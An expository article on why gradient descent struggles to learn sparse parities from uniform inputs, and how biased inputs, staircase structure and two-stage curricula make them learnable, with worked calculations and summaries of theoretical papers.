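# Curricula and biased inputs as ways to learn parities that gradient descent cannot learn from uniform data

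## Sparse parities and why gradient descent struggles with them on uniform inputs

A parity function takes a string of bits and returns whether an even or an odd number of certain bits are set. It is a standard test case in computational learning theory, which studies how much data and computing time a program needs to infer a rule from examples. The rule is short and easy to compute, but a neural network trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's weights in small steps to reduce its average error, can take impractically long to find it when the input bits are random. The same network often learns the rule quickly if some of the training inputs are biased towards one bit value, or if easier examples come before harder ones. A training schedule whose data change in this way over time is called a curriculum.

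### A product of hidden bits

Each bit is +1 or −1, with −1 standing for a set bit. A k-parity, or sparse parity, is the product of k hidden bits out of d, where k is small compared with d. The product is +1 when an even number of those k bits are −1, and −1 otherwise. The k hidden positions are called the relevant bits, or the support, S. A learner receives inputs labeled with this product and has to predict the labels of new inputs, which in practice means finding S. Inputs are uniform when their bits are independent fair coin flips.

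Suppose d = 3 and the label is x₁x₂. There are eight possible inputs, all equally likely. A learner that wrongly guesses x₁x₃ has one of its two bits right:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | label x₁x₂ | guess x₁x₃ | match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | yes |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | no |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | no |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | no |
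| −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | no |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | yes |

The guess matches the label on four of the eight rows, as a coin toss would on average. The single bit x₁ and x₂x₃ also match the label on four rows each.

Any two different parities have zero correlation on uniform inputs, so they are called orthogonal. When the two are multiplied together, a bit that occurs in both is squared, and since its square is 1, it drops out. This leaves a product of the bits that belong to only one of the two sets. These bits are independent, so the average of their product is the product of their averages, which is zero because a fair bit averages zero.

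The consequence for a learner is severe. If the label is x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ and the guess is x₁x₂x₃x₄x₆, the product of the two is x₅x₆, which averages zero. Four correct bits out of five score 50%, the same as five wrong ones. As Barak, Edelman and colleagues, in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, pointed out in 2022, correlation with the label cannot tell the learner which of its guessed positions are right unless all of them are. (The cancellation needs fair bits, and biased inputs remove the obstacle.)

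With d = 100, there are 75,287,520 ways to choose five relevant bits and about 5.4 × 10^20 ways to choose twenty. A learner that can only test whole guesses has to search through these possibilities without finding out how close each wrong guess was.

### The data contain the answer

Sparse parities are hard to learn even though a small number of random examples contains enough information to identify S. A wrong candidate matches the label of a random example half the time, so each new example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates. After 40 examples, the expected number of wrong 5-bit candidates remaining is 75,287,519 divided by 2^40, or roughly 0.00007. In general, a number of examples proportional to k log d is enough to identify S. How much computation it takes to find S from those examples is the open question.

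When the labels are noiseless, parities can be learned quickly by Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for solving simultaneous equations. If the bits are written as 0 and 1, the label is the sum of the relevant bits modulo 2. Each example is then a linear equation in d unknowns, one per position, where the unknown is 1 if that position is relevant and 0 otherwise. Slightly more than d random examples determine all the unknowns with high probability, and Gaussian elimination solves the system in about d³ elementary operations. For d = 100 that is about a million operations, regardless of k.

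Blum, Kalai and Wasserman explain in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* that elimination fails on noisy labels because it adds examples together, and the errors accumulate in the sums. If noise flips a quarter of the labels, the sum of s labels is correct with probability 1/2 + (1/2)^(s+1), which is about 50.05% for ten examples. Their algorithm forms the needed sums from fewer examples and runs in time 2^(O(d/log d)), only slightly better than exponential. The hardness results for gradient descent hold even when every label is correct. They depend instead on a restriction on how the learner can access its data.

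### Learners that receive only averages

Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query (SQ) model, which restricts a learner to approximate averages over the data instead of individual examples. The learner submits a tolerance τ and a query, which is a function φ(x, y) of an input and its label with values between −1 and 1. It receives a number within τ of the true average of φ over the data. Blum and colleagues note that averaging φ over roughly 1/τ² random examples achieves this accuracy, so a tolerance of 0.01 corresponds to about 10,000 examples. Gaussian elimination falls outside the model because it combines individual examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats parities as the standard case that separates algorithms with access to raw samples from those with access only to averages.

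Gradient descent looks like a method of averages too, because each step uses the gradient of the error averaged over data. To make this precise, theorists study noisy gradient descent. Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, define it by the update

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η·g(θ(t)) + ξ(t),

where θ holds the network's weights, η is the step size, g is the average gradient of the squared error and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ. Inside g, they clip the derivative of the network's output on each input to length at most R. Without clipping, a network could magnify a minute signal until it towered over the noise. They count training as efficient when R, η and 1/τ grow no faster than a polynomial in d. For the squared error, the label enters g only as the average of the label times a derivative of the network, that is, as a correlation.

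The lower bound then takes a few lines.

1. The label y has only two values, so any query splits into φ(x, y) = a(x) + y·b(x), with b between −1 and 1. The average of a(x) is the same whatever S is. All information about S sits in the average of y·b(x), which is the correlation between b and the true parity.
2. Parities are orthogonal, and each has an average square of 1. The squared correlations of one function b with all the different parities therefore add up to at most the average of b², which is at most 1. (This is Pythagoras's theorem in many dimensions.)
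3. It follows that at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation with b larger than τ.
4. For all the other candidates, the average of a(x) is a valid response. The learner gets the same number for each of them and cannot tell them apart.

One query therefore tests at most about 1/τ² candidates. To cover them all with q queries, a learner needs q/τ² to be on the order of "d choose k", which grows as d^k when k is constant. This is the d^Ω(k) lower bound cited in the literature.

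In the example with d = 100 and k = 5, a tolerance of 0.01 lets each query test 10,000 candidates, so the learner needs about 7,500 queries. If it estimates each response from 10,000 fresh examples, it uses about 75 million examples, or one per candidate. A finer tolerance does not reduce this total, because it cuts the number of queries and raises the number of examples per query by the same factor. With k = 20, the learner needs about 5 × 10^16 queries at the same tolerance, which would take 1,700 years at a million queries per second.

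The sketch allows the least helpful response within the tolerance, but real noise is not adversarial. Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, addressed this by analyzing random noise. They used a quantity called cross-predictability, which is the average squared correlation between two functions drawn at random from the class. For k-parities, the squared correlation is 1 if the two draws coincide and 0 otherwise, so the cross-predictability is 1 divided by "d choose k". They proved that noisy gradient descent fails on a random member of the class whenever the cross-predictability shrinks faster than every inverse polynomial in d, which happens as soon as k grows with d. For random parities of any size, exponentially small noise in the gradients is enough to make it fail.

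Gradient descent seems to fail on parities because the error surface is nearly flat, more than because it gets stuck in bad local minima. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, studied tree tensor networks, a simplified model that can express every parity and can be analyzed exactly. They proved that every local minimum of least norm is a global minimum. A half-learned parity sits at a saddle point where the error surface becomes flatter as the number of inputs rises, so gradient descent has almost no slope to follow even though a descending path exists.

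### Small k: expensive but possible

For constant k, the bound d^Ω(k) is polynomial in d, so learning requires a lot of computation but is not ruled out. Ordinary training comes fairly close to this bound. Barak and colleagues trained networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, on every combination of d = 10, 20 or 30 with k = 2, 3 or 4. They tried fifteen network configurations, including two-layer networks of several widths and single neurons with oscillating activations, along with three initialisations, three loss functions and batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. For every combination, at least one of four learning rates led to a perfect solution within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. The number of steps grew roughly as d^O(k).

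Error curves from these runs stay flat for a long time and then drop suddenly, but the network is learning during the plateau. Barak and colleagues showed that the weights on the relevant bits grow steadily while the error stays flat. Other evidence also suggests that training is not a blind search. A million runs of one setting produced no early successes, though random search would sometimes succeed at once. The time to success also depended mainly on the initial weights and hardly on which examples the network saw.

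That growth comes from a small imbalance in the first gradient. According to Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, the gradient's correlation with a k-parity is of order d^(−(k−1)/2) on relevant positions and d^(−(k+1)/2) elsewhere. With d = 100 and k = 5, these are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, ignoring constants. Detecting a signal of 1 in 10,000 by averaging over random examples takes about 100 million of them, or d^(k−1).

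Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, proved that a variant of SGD that uses only the sign of each gradient entry can learn with about d^(k−1) examples and a network of 2^Θ(k) neurons. Since each example requires a gradient with d entries per neuron, the total work is again about d^k. This match with the lower bound is theoretical and concerns only growth rates. In the experiments of Barak and colleagues, the measured exponent became worse on larger problems, so performance was near the limit only on small ones. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) extends their analysis to study how network width trades against gradient precision and training time.

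### A class of functions or a single function

The SQ bound rules out a single algorithm that learns all or most k-parities. It does not apply to any particular parity, since an algorithm could have the right answer built in and return it without looking at data. Yet networks also fail on particular parities. Abbe and Sandon trained a network with three hidden layers on images of a 13 × 13 grid in which each square was black with probability one half, and the label was the parity of the number of black squares. The network fitted its 1,000 training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Gaussian elimination would have needed fewer than 200 of those images to learn the parity.

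Symmetry explains part of this. Drawing all initial weights independently from the same distribution makes the input positions interchangeable. If training then learned the parity of the first twenty bits, it would learn the parity of any other twenty bits with the same probability, because shuffling the positions changes neither the distribution of the initial weights nor that of the uniform inputs. A network that fails on most 20-bit parities must therefore fail on each of them. Abbe and Boix-Adserà turned this observation into a general theorem that also applies to other symmetries. For example, *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (Pozdnyakov, 2026) uses rotations of a number's encoded digits to show that noisy gradient descent on fully connected networks cannot learn the Möbius function, whose sign depends on whether a number without repeated prime factors has an even or odd number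 of them.

The shuffling argument gives no result for the full parity, with k = d, because there is only one such function and shuffling its inputs leaves it unchanged. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, closed part of this gap with a different argument. They considered networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons (each outputs its weighted input sum when that is positive and zero otherwise). The initial weights are Gaussian, and training uses perturbed gradient descent, which adds Gaussian noise at each step. The training objective rewards correlation between the network's output and the label. They first showed that, for Gaussian weights, the squared correlation between a neuron's on–off state and a parity over S is on average below 6·exp(−|S|/4). The gradients are therefore tiny almost everywhere a random walk is likely to go, so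 the noise outweighs them and training behaves almost exactly like a random walk. After T steps, the correlation between output and label is still below exp(−|S|/18), with probability very close to 1.

This holds for any fixed parity above a minimal size. For a network with n hidden neurons and noise of standard deviation σ, the theorem requires |S| to be at least 72 times the larger of ln(6ndσ) and ln(5ndσ²(T+1)). Because these constants are large, at d = 100 with 100 neurons, σ = 1 and 1,000 steps, the parity would need at least 1,277 bits, more than the 100 available. At d = 2,000, with the rest unchanged, the full parity is large enough and the correlation stays below 10^−48. So the theorem describes what happens as parities become long. It cannot cover parities of constant size, because SGD learns those. Shoshani and Shamir proved a version for the more common squared error, but only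 for a single neuron. They list wider networks with that loss, and SGD itself, as open problems.

Whether gradient descent learns a parity can depend on the initial weights. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, proved that a two-layer ReLU network learns the full parity in polynomial time if its first-layer weights start as random signs, +1 or −1, but fails if they start as Gaussian numbers. Sign weights help because a neuron's input sum w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d determines how many terms equal −1, and that number determines the product of all the terms, which is the full parity up to a fixed sign. The result still holds if small Gaussian noise, up to order 1/d, is added to the signs. Sign weights don't help in this way with a sparse parity, because the sum mixes the k relevant bits with all the others.

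### Gradient descent with fine precision

The theorems also differ from practice, where most practitioners add no noise to their gradients and use small batches. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) shows when this matters. If b is the batch size and ρ the numerical precision of the gradients (a smaller ρ is finer), SGD has exactly the power of SQ learning when bρ² is large enough. When bρ is small enough, SGD can simulate any algorithm that learns from samples, including Gaussian elimination. The claim that gradient descent cannot learn parities is therefore false unless its conditions are included.

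The simulations that prove this use purpose-built networks, with memory and computing modules encoded in carefully chosen initial weights that ordinary random initialisation would not produce. Shoshani and Shamir conjecture that parities are hard for SGD on an extremely broad class of architectures, but how to define that class is an open problem. Informal retellings can easily omit these conditions, which matter when applying the result elsewhere, as in the discussion of language models in the LessWrong post *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted*.

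### Staircases and leaps

The number of bits a function depends on and its degree as a polynomial do not determine how hard it is to learn from uniform inputs. For example, x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ differ in difficulty, although both depend on three hidden bits and have degree three.

For the parity x₁x₂x₃, every single bit and every pair of bits has zero correlation with the output. A learner that tests correlations has to test the triples, and there are 161,700 of them when d = 100. The longer function has a correlation of 1 with x₁, so testing the 100 single bits finds it. The learner then tests the product of x₁ with each of the other 99 bits and finds x₁x₂. Another 98 tests find x₁x₂x₃, for a total of at most 297 coarse queries.

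In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) named such functions staircases. The simpler parts of a staircase correlate with the output, so learning one part helps to find the next. They proved that a layer-by-layer gradient method learns staircases in polynomial time by building each feature from those it has already learned.

Most functions fall between perfect staircases and bare parities, and the leap measures where. When the target is written as a sum of products of bits and the products are put in some order, each product adds some number of bits that occur in none of the earlier ones. The leap is the largest of these numbers, minimized over all orders. It is the largest number of new relevant bits that a learner must find at once if it takes the products in the best order.

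- x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 1.
- x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 2, because x₂ and x₃ arrive together.
- x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ has leap 4.
- A k-parity has leap k. It consists of one product, so no order can help.

Abbe and colleagues (2023) conjecture that SGD on a standard fully connected network learns a target of leap L in about d^(L−1) steps, or d steps when L is 1, provided that the number of relevant bits stays fixed as d grows. The conjecture excludes some special choices of coefficients. For uniform bits, they prove a matching lower bound of order d^L for learners that use correlational queries, but the upper bound remains a conjecture. Their proof of the upper bound covers Gaussian inputs and a particular family of targets, with the network's two layers trained one after the other. They also ran ordinary SGD on 100 uniform bits, with a target that was a sum of four nested products of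 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. As expected, the network learned the products one after another, and the error plateaued before each drop.

For a parity of six bits, the conjecture predicts about d^5 steps, which is 10^10 at d = 100 if we ignore constants. Adding the product of the first three bits to the target reduces the prediction to about d^2, or 10,000 steps, and a full staircase over the same six bits reduces it to about 100.

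## What a biased input distribution reveals about the relevant bits

A parity correlates with single bits and with partly correct guesses when the input bits are biased towards one value, but not when they are uniform. Suppose the bits are independent and each has mean μ between 0 and 1, so it equals +1 with probability p = (1+μ)/2. A learner can then find the relevant bits by comparing the label with each bit in turn.

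### Testing one bit at a time

Since the bits are independent, a k-parity y averages μ^k. Multiplying y by a single bit xᵢ gives one of two results:

- If xᵢ is relevant, it now occurs twice and drops out. The remaining k−1 bits have an average product of μ^(k−1).
- If xᵢ is irrelevant, the product has k+1 different bits and averages μ^(k+1).

The covariance of xᵢ and y is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The latter is μ · μ^k = μ^(k+1) whether or not the bit is relevant, so the covariance is μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1) for a relevant bit and 0 for an irrelevant one.

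*A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (Cornacchia and Mossel, 2023) includes an experiment with d = 100, k = 20 and p = 39/40, which makes μ = 0.95. The covariance between a relevant bit and the label is then 0.3774 − 0.3406, or about 0.037. Even a covariance this small is easy to detect. Inputs have 2.5 bits equal to −1 on average, and 91% of inputs have at most one −1 among the 20 relevant bits. When a relevant bit equals −1, it is usually the only relevant bit that does, and the label averages −0.377. The label averages +0.358 whatever the value of an irrelevant bit.

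Out of 5,000 examples, about 125 have a −1 in any given position. The average of 125 labels has a standard error of about 0.08, and the gap between −0.377 and +0.358 is nearly nine times as large, so a few thousand examples are enough to pick out all 20 bits with high probability. A statistical-query learner needs 100 queries, one per bit, with a tolerance of 0.018. The lower bound for the same parity on uniform inputs was about 5 × 10^16 queries at a tolerance of 0.01.

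Cornacchia and Mossel point out that this method also works with random label noise, which makes Gaussian elimination fail. If noise flips a quarter of the labels, every covariance halves, and the learner needs about four times as many examples.

### Partly correct guesses

A similar calculation applies to whole guesses. Let S and S′ be two sets of k positions. In the product of their parities, every shared bit drops out, which leaves 2k − 2|S∩S′| bits. The covariance of the two parities is therefore

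μ^(2k − 2|S∩S′|) − μ^(2k).

(The formula in Cornacchia and Mossel's introduction has 2k − |S∩S′| in the first exponent, without the factor 2. Setting S′ = S exposes the slip: the covariance of a parity with itself is its variance, 1 − μ^(2k), and only the exponent with the factor 2 gives that.)

For k = 20, the covariance depends on the number of correct positions in the guess as follows:

| correct positions | covariance, μ = 0.95 | covariance, uniform inputs |
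|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.086 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.230 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.470 | 0 |
| 19 | 0.774 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.871 | 1 |

On biased inputs, each additional correct position in a guess raises the covariance between the guessed parity and the target, so a learner can improve the guess step by step. The statistical query lower bound for uniform inputs does not apply, because it relies on different parities being orthogonal.

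### How much bias is best

The covariance of a relevant bit xᵢ with the label is μ^(k−1)(1 − μ²). The factor μ^(k−1) is small when the bias is weak, because the other k−1 relevant bits then often flip the label and hide the effect of xᵢ. The factor 1 − μ² is small when the bias is strong, because xᵢ then rarely varies. The covariance is largest at μ² = (k−1)/(k+1), where μ is close to 1 − 1/k. For k = 20 the best value is about 0.951, so μ = 0.95 is almost ideal.

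| μ | average number of −1s among 20 relevant bits | covariance of a relevant bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.0000014 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.026 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.037 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.016 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

At the best μ, the covariance is about 0.74/k, so the number of examples needed grows no faster than about k² log d, and the learner has only d averages to compute. With a fixed μ, the number of examples grows exponentially in k. At μ = 0.5, each additional relevant bit halves the covariance and quadruples the number of examples. For k = 20, a learner at μ = 0.5 would need about 2 × 10^13 examples to match the reliability of 5,000 examples at μ = 0.95. Cornacchia and Mossel also distinguish between a fixed bias and one that depends on k. They suggest p = 1 − 1/k, or μ = 1 − 2/k. This gives a slightly smaller covariance than the best μ but still keeps the number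 of examples and the amount of computation polynomial.

The same pattern shows up in training. Cornacchia and Mossel trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons on a parity of 10 bits out of 100, using biased inputs first and uniform inputs afterwards. They varied p from 0.001 to 0.999. Training took longer than 100,000 steps when p was near 1/2, and also at both extremes. At p = 0.999, nine inputs out of ten consist entirely of +1s, so most examples are identical. The fastest runs had p fairly close to 0 or 1. (A bias towards −1 works equally well, since the covariance has the same size when μ changes sign.)

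### The first gradient step

A network's first gradient contains the same averages as these tests, so the network does not have to run them explicitly. In Cornacchia and Mossel's analysis, the first-layer weights of a two-layer network start at zero, and the thresholds keep every neuron active. The gradient for the weight on xᵢ is then proportional to the average of xᵢ·y. With the hinge loss, a standard loss for classification, one step moves relevant weights in proportion to μ^(k−1) and the others in proportion to μ^(k+1), so all the weights grow, but the relevant ones grow slightly more.

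Cornacchia and Mossel also use the covariance loss, which subtracts the averages of the label and of the network's output before comparing the two. With this loss, the first gradient step changes the relevant weights in proportion to μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1) and leaves the others at zero, apart from sampling error. They set the learning rate inversely proportional to this difference, so every relevant weight ends up near 1/k. Each neuron then receives the sum of the relevant bits, which determines how many of them are −1 and hence the parity. The covariance loss is uncommon in practice, and its main advantage is that it simplifies the proof.

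At the best bias for k = 5, a relevant bit has a covariance of 0.148 with the label for any d. On uniform inputs with d = 100, the corresponding signal was about 1 in 10,000.

### A biased parity is a staircase

Biased inputs also change the leap of a parity. Write each bit as xᵢ = μ + zᵢ, where zᵢ is the centred bit, which averages zero. Multiplying out a 3-parity gives

x₁x₂x₃ = μ³ + μ²(z₁ + z₂ + z₃) + μ(z₁z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₃) + z₁z₂z₃.

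In general, each subset T of the relevant bits contributes the product of its centred bits to the target, with coefficient μ^(k−|T|). The centred bits are independent with mean zero, so these products are orthogonal under the biased distribution, just as parities are under the uniform one. When μ ≠ 0, the target contains products of every size from 1 to k, so it is a staircase with leap 1. At μ = 0 only the full product remains, and the leap is k again.

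The bias determines how much each level contributes to the label. The label's average square is 1, and the terms with t centred bits account for a share equal to the binomial probability of t successes in k trials, each with success probability 1 − μ². For k = 20 and μ = 0.95, the constant accounts for 13%, single bits for 28%, pairs for 28%, triples for 18% and larger products for 12%. The product of all 20 centred bits accounts for about 6 × 10^−21, whereas on uniform inputs it is the entire label. A network trained only on biased inputs can therefore fail on uniform ones, even though the single bits are enough to find S.

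Abbe and colleagues noted the connection in their 2021 work on staircases. They considered bits with mean 1/2 and k of about log₂ d. The expansion then has about d terms, few enough for their layer-by-layer method. The square of a centred bit is not constant, so the neurons' activation would have to be modified. They expected their proof to carry over with this change, but they only sketched the extension.

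Some functions of a few bits remain hard to learn even when the inputs are biased. Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025), in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, observe that for any fixed bias, the product of k centred bits is still hard because its expansion has only one term. Such targets are rare when the bias is chosen at random.

### A network with a parity module

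The first proof that gradient descent can exploit independent biased bits used a specially designed model. In *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels*, Malach, Kamath and colleagues (2021) considered data in which a share α of the inputs have bits with mean 1/2 and the rest are uniform. Their model has one trainable weight θᵢ per input bit. While the weights are near zero, the model behaves like the linear predictor 2(θ₁x₁ + … + θ_dx_d). Once some weights reach 3/d, a fixed module instead outputs the product of the bits with those weights.

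One gradient step from zero is enough:

1. The gradient for θᵢ is −2 times the average of xᵢ·y. The uniform inputs contribute nothing to this average. The biased ones contribute α/2^(k−1) if xᵢ is relevant and α/2^(k+1) if it is not.
2. With a learning rate of 2^k/(αd), the step moves relevant weights to 4/d and the others to 1/d.
3. An error of up to α/2^k in the gradient shifts a weight by at most 1/d. Relevant weights therefore end at 3/d or above, and the others at 2/d or below.
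4. The module selects exactly the relevant bits, and the model computes the parity without error on biased and uniform inputs alike.

Because the mean is fixed at 1/2, the required gradient precision grows exponentially with k. It stays polynomial in d only for k up to about log₂ d.

The proof shows that a gradient step can locate the relevant bits, but the model it uses has their multiplication built in. An ordinary network has to learn the multiplication too. Malach and colleagues tested this with a two-layer ReLU network of 128 hidden neurons, with d = 128 and k = log₂ 128 = 7. The network learned the parity when some of the inputs were biased. Their main purpose was a comparison with kernel methods, which fit a linear predictor to features fixed in advance. They proved that, for suitable α and k, no kernel method with polynomially many features does appreciably better on this data than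 always predicting zero.

### Correlated relevant bits, and whether they leak the answer

A year earlier, Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, had proved a result for a standard two-layer network, but with a different input distribution. In their distribution, k is odd and half of the inputs are uniform. In the other half, the relevant bits are either all +1 or all −1, with equal probability, while the irrelevant bits are still uniform. Since k is odd, the product of k equal bits is that same bit, so every relevant bit matches the label on these inputs. Over the whole distribution, each relevant bit has a correlation of 1/2 with the label, however large k is, and matches it 75% of the time.

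The proof again depends on the first gradient step, to which the uniform inputs contribute almost nothing. Some neurons start with weights on the relevant bits that sum to zero. On the correlated inputs, flipping all the relevant bits together reverses the label but leaves such a neuron's input sum unchanged, so the gradient on every irrelevant weight cancels, while the gradient on the relevant weights stays large. A random neuron's relevant weights sum to zero with probability of order 1/√k, so a wide enough network contains many such neurons. After one step, each of them responds almost entirely to the sum of the relevant bits, and further training combines them into the parity.

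The guarantee requires k to be at most of order d^(1/10) and the network to have at least order k^7 log k neurons. Ignoring constants, k = 3 requires d to be at least about 59,000. Daniely and Malach also proved that a linear predictor on fixed features fails on the uniform half of the data unless the number of features or the size of its weights is exponential in k.

The paper supplements its proof with an experiment on strips of handwritten digits, each labeled by the parity of its digits' sum. With three digits per strip, a network with one hidden layer reached almost 80% accuracy, while linear models barely beat guessing. This supports the comparison with linear methods but provides little evidence about finding the relevant bits, since every digit was relevant.

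Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, object that Daniely and Malach's distribution allows "leaky labels", because S, the set of relevant bits, can be identified from the inputs alone. The product of two relevant bits averages 1/2, and the product of any other pair averages zero. With d = 100, a learner could find S by checking all 4,950 pairs, without seeing any labels. Whoever generates such data must also know S beforehand.

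Malach and colleagues deliberately built an even plainer leak. In their "leaky parities," a share α of the examples have +1 on every relevant bit, −1 on every other bit, and a random label. The random labels are useless, but these examples make the average of each bit α if it is relevant and −α if it is not.

The objection is correct about how easy the problem is, and it weakens the result as evidence that networks can find hidden bits in data that nobody arranged around the answer. The separation from linear methods still holds, because they fail on the same data, and the network in the proof does find S through the labels. The objection does not apply to independent bits with a common mean, because their distribution is the same for every S and only the labels carry information about which bits matter. Choosing a good bias requires a rough idea of k but no knowledge of S.

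Real data may also have a link between the structure of the inputs and the label. Shi, Wei and Liang (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, modeled practical data as a mixture of patterns that determine the label and background patterns that do not. They proved that networks use this structure to find good features among exponentially many candidates. Whether a given dataset has this structure is an empirical question.

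Relevant bits can also be identified without any bias or leak if successive inputs are related. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) studies a random walk that flips one input bit at a time. A flip changes the parity only if the flipped bit is relevant, so a learner that records which flips change the label finds S after about d log k steps. Noisy gradient descent with large batches and standard losses, which score each example separately, still faces a barrier similar to the one for independent uniform inputs. To benefit from the walk, training has to use the change from one example to the next.

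## Training on biased inputs first and uniform inputs second

Biased inputs reveal which bits are relevant, but the learner still has to compute the parity on uniform inputs, which are very different. With d = 100 and p = 39/40, a biased input has 2.5 bits equal to −1 on average. A uniform input has about 50, and it has fewer than 30 only about once in 60,000 draws. Training only on biased inputs therefore gives the network almost no examples that resemble uniform inputs.

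### What biased inputs leave out

Suppose a network has already found the 20 relevant bits and only needs to learn how the label depends on the number of −1s among them. The label is +1 for none, −1 for one, +1 for two, and it keeps alternating up to 20. Biased and uniform inputs cover very different parts of this pattern:

| −1s among the 20 relevant bits | share of biased inputs (p = 39/40) | share of uniform inputs |
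|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 91.2% | 0.002% |
| 2–3 | 8.7% | 0.13% |
| 4–5 | 0.14% | 1.9% |
| 6–14 | 0.0007% | 95.9% |
| 15–20 | almost none | 2.1% |

A rule that gives the right label when there are at most three −1s and outputs +1 otherwise is correct on 99.99% of the biased inputs and 50.1% of the uniform ones. Training on biased data alone therefore gives a network almost no signal to distinguish the true parity from this rule.

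The gap also appears in experiments. In *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning*, Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons on a parity of 25 bits out of 50. The training inputs were uniform, biased with μ = 0.96 (one −1 per input on average), or an equal mixture of the two. After a million steps, only the network trained on the mixture could predict the labels of uniform inputs.

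A network with built-in multiplication, like the parity module of Malach and colleagues, does not have this problem. A more recent example is *Learning High-Dimensional Parity Functions with Product Networks using Gradient Descent*, a 2026 project by the telecoms company Orange and the engineering school Télécom Paris. It combines a product-based architecture with low-weight inputs, and provides a convergence guarantee and results on very large parities.

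### The two stages

Cornacchia and Mossel deal with the two problems one after the other. Their learner has access to an oracle, an idealized source that supplies correctly labeled examples at any bias the learner asks for. Training then has two stages:

1. In the biased stage, the network takes a single gradient step on a large batch of biased inputs. Only the first-layer weights change, and the step separates the relevant weights from the others.
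2. In the uniform stage, the first layer stays fixed, and the network trains its second layer on uniform inputs.

The uniform stage is easy because the network has already found the relevant bits. Take a neuron that outputs 1 when at most 10 of the 20 relevant bits are −1, and 0 otherwise. On uniform inputs, its output times the label averages 0.088, which a learner can detect with about a thousand examples. By comparison, for an untrained network with d = 100 and k = 20, the formula for the first gradient on uniform inputs gives a signal of about 10^−19, ignoring constants. With the first layer fixed, the network's output is also linear in the remaining weights, so the error surface is convex, with no bad local minima, and standard results guarantee that SGD converges.

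The resources needed for the biased stage depend on the loss function. With the covariance loss, every neuron receives only the sum of the k relevant bits. This sum has only k+1 possible values, so about k neurons with different thresholds are enough to build parity's alternating pattern.

With the hinge loss, the proof has to work around the irrelevant weights. If the learning rate brings the relevant weights to 1, the irrelevant ones end up at μ². Cornacchia and Mossel choose a bias so strong that μ² = 1 − 1/(2(d−k)). Each neuron then receives

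A − B/(2(d−k)),

where A is the sum of all d bits and B is the sum of the irrelevant ones. A can only change in steps of 2, and the correction is never larger than 1/2. The total therefore determines both A and B, much as a price of 37.25 determines both the dollars and the cents. Subtracting B from A gives the sum of the relevant bits.

This works in theory, but the network needs about d² neurons with closely spaced thresholds, and the weights must be accurate enough to preserve differences of order 1/d. The bias is also extreme. For d = 100 and k = 20, about 86% of the inputs in the biased stage consist entirely of +1s.

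Ignoring constants, logarithms and the dependence on the target accuracy, the two theorems give these costs:

| loss | hidden neurons | batch size | steps | total operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hinge | d² | d^10 | d^6 | d^19 |
| covariance | k | d²k³ | k⁴ | d³k⁸ |

The total also includes a factor of d, because each neuron reads d bits of every example.

With d = 100 and k = 20, the covariance bound is about 2.6 × 10^16 operations and the hinge bound is 10^38. There are only about 10^30 parities on 100 bits, so the hinge-loss guarantee is worse than trying every parity. The bounds matter for the theory because neither power of d depends on k. Noisy gradient descent on uniform inputs needs d^Ω(k), which exceeds both bounds once d and k are large enough.

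*Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (2026) applies the same idea to a different kind of target. It considers points drawn from a Gaussian distribution and labeled by which side of a plane they fall on, when one side is rare and a constant share of the labels is wrong. If the rare side has probability p, the complexity of the best known efficient learner and the statistical query lower bound both grow as 1/p². To address this, the paper proposes a two-stage curriculum in which the learner computes an average on slightly different data, because that average gives too little information on the original data. Unlike the curriculum for parities, this one can keep the same input distribution in both stages.

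### Conditions of the theorems

Both theorems assume that k is even, and the hinge-loss theorem also requires d to be even and k to be at most d/2. The limit on k keeps μ^k from becoming too small at the chosen bias. Assuming that k is even looks more like a convenience, since the number of −1s also determines the parity when k is odd.

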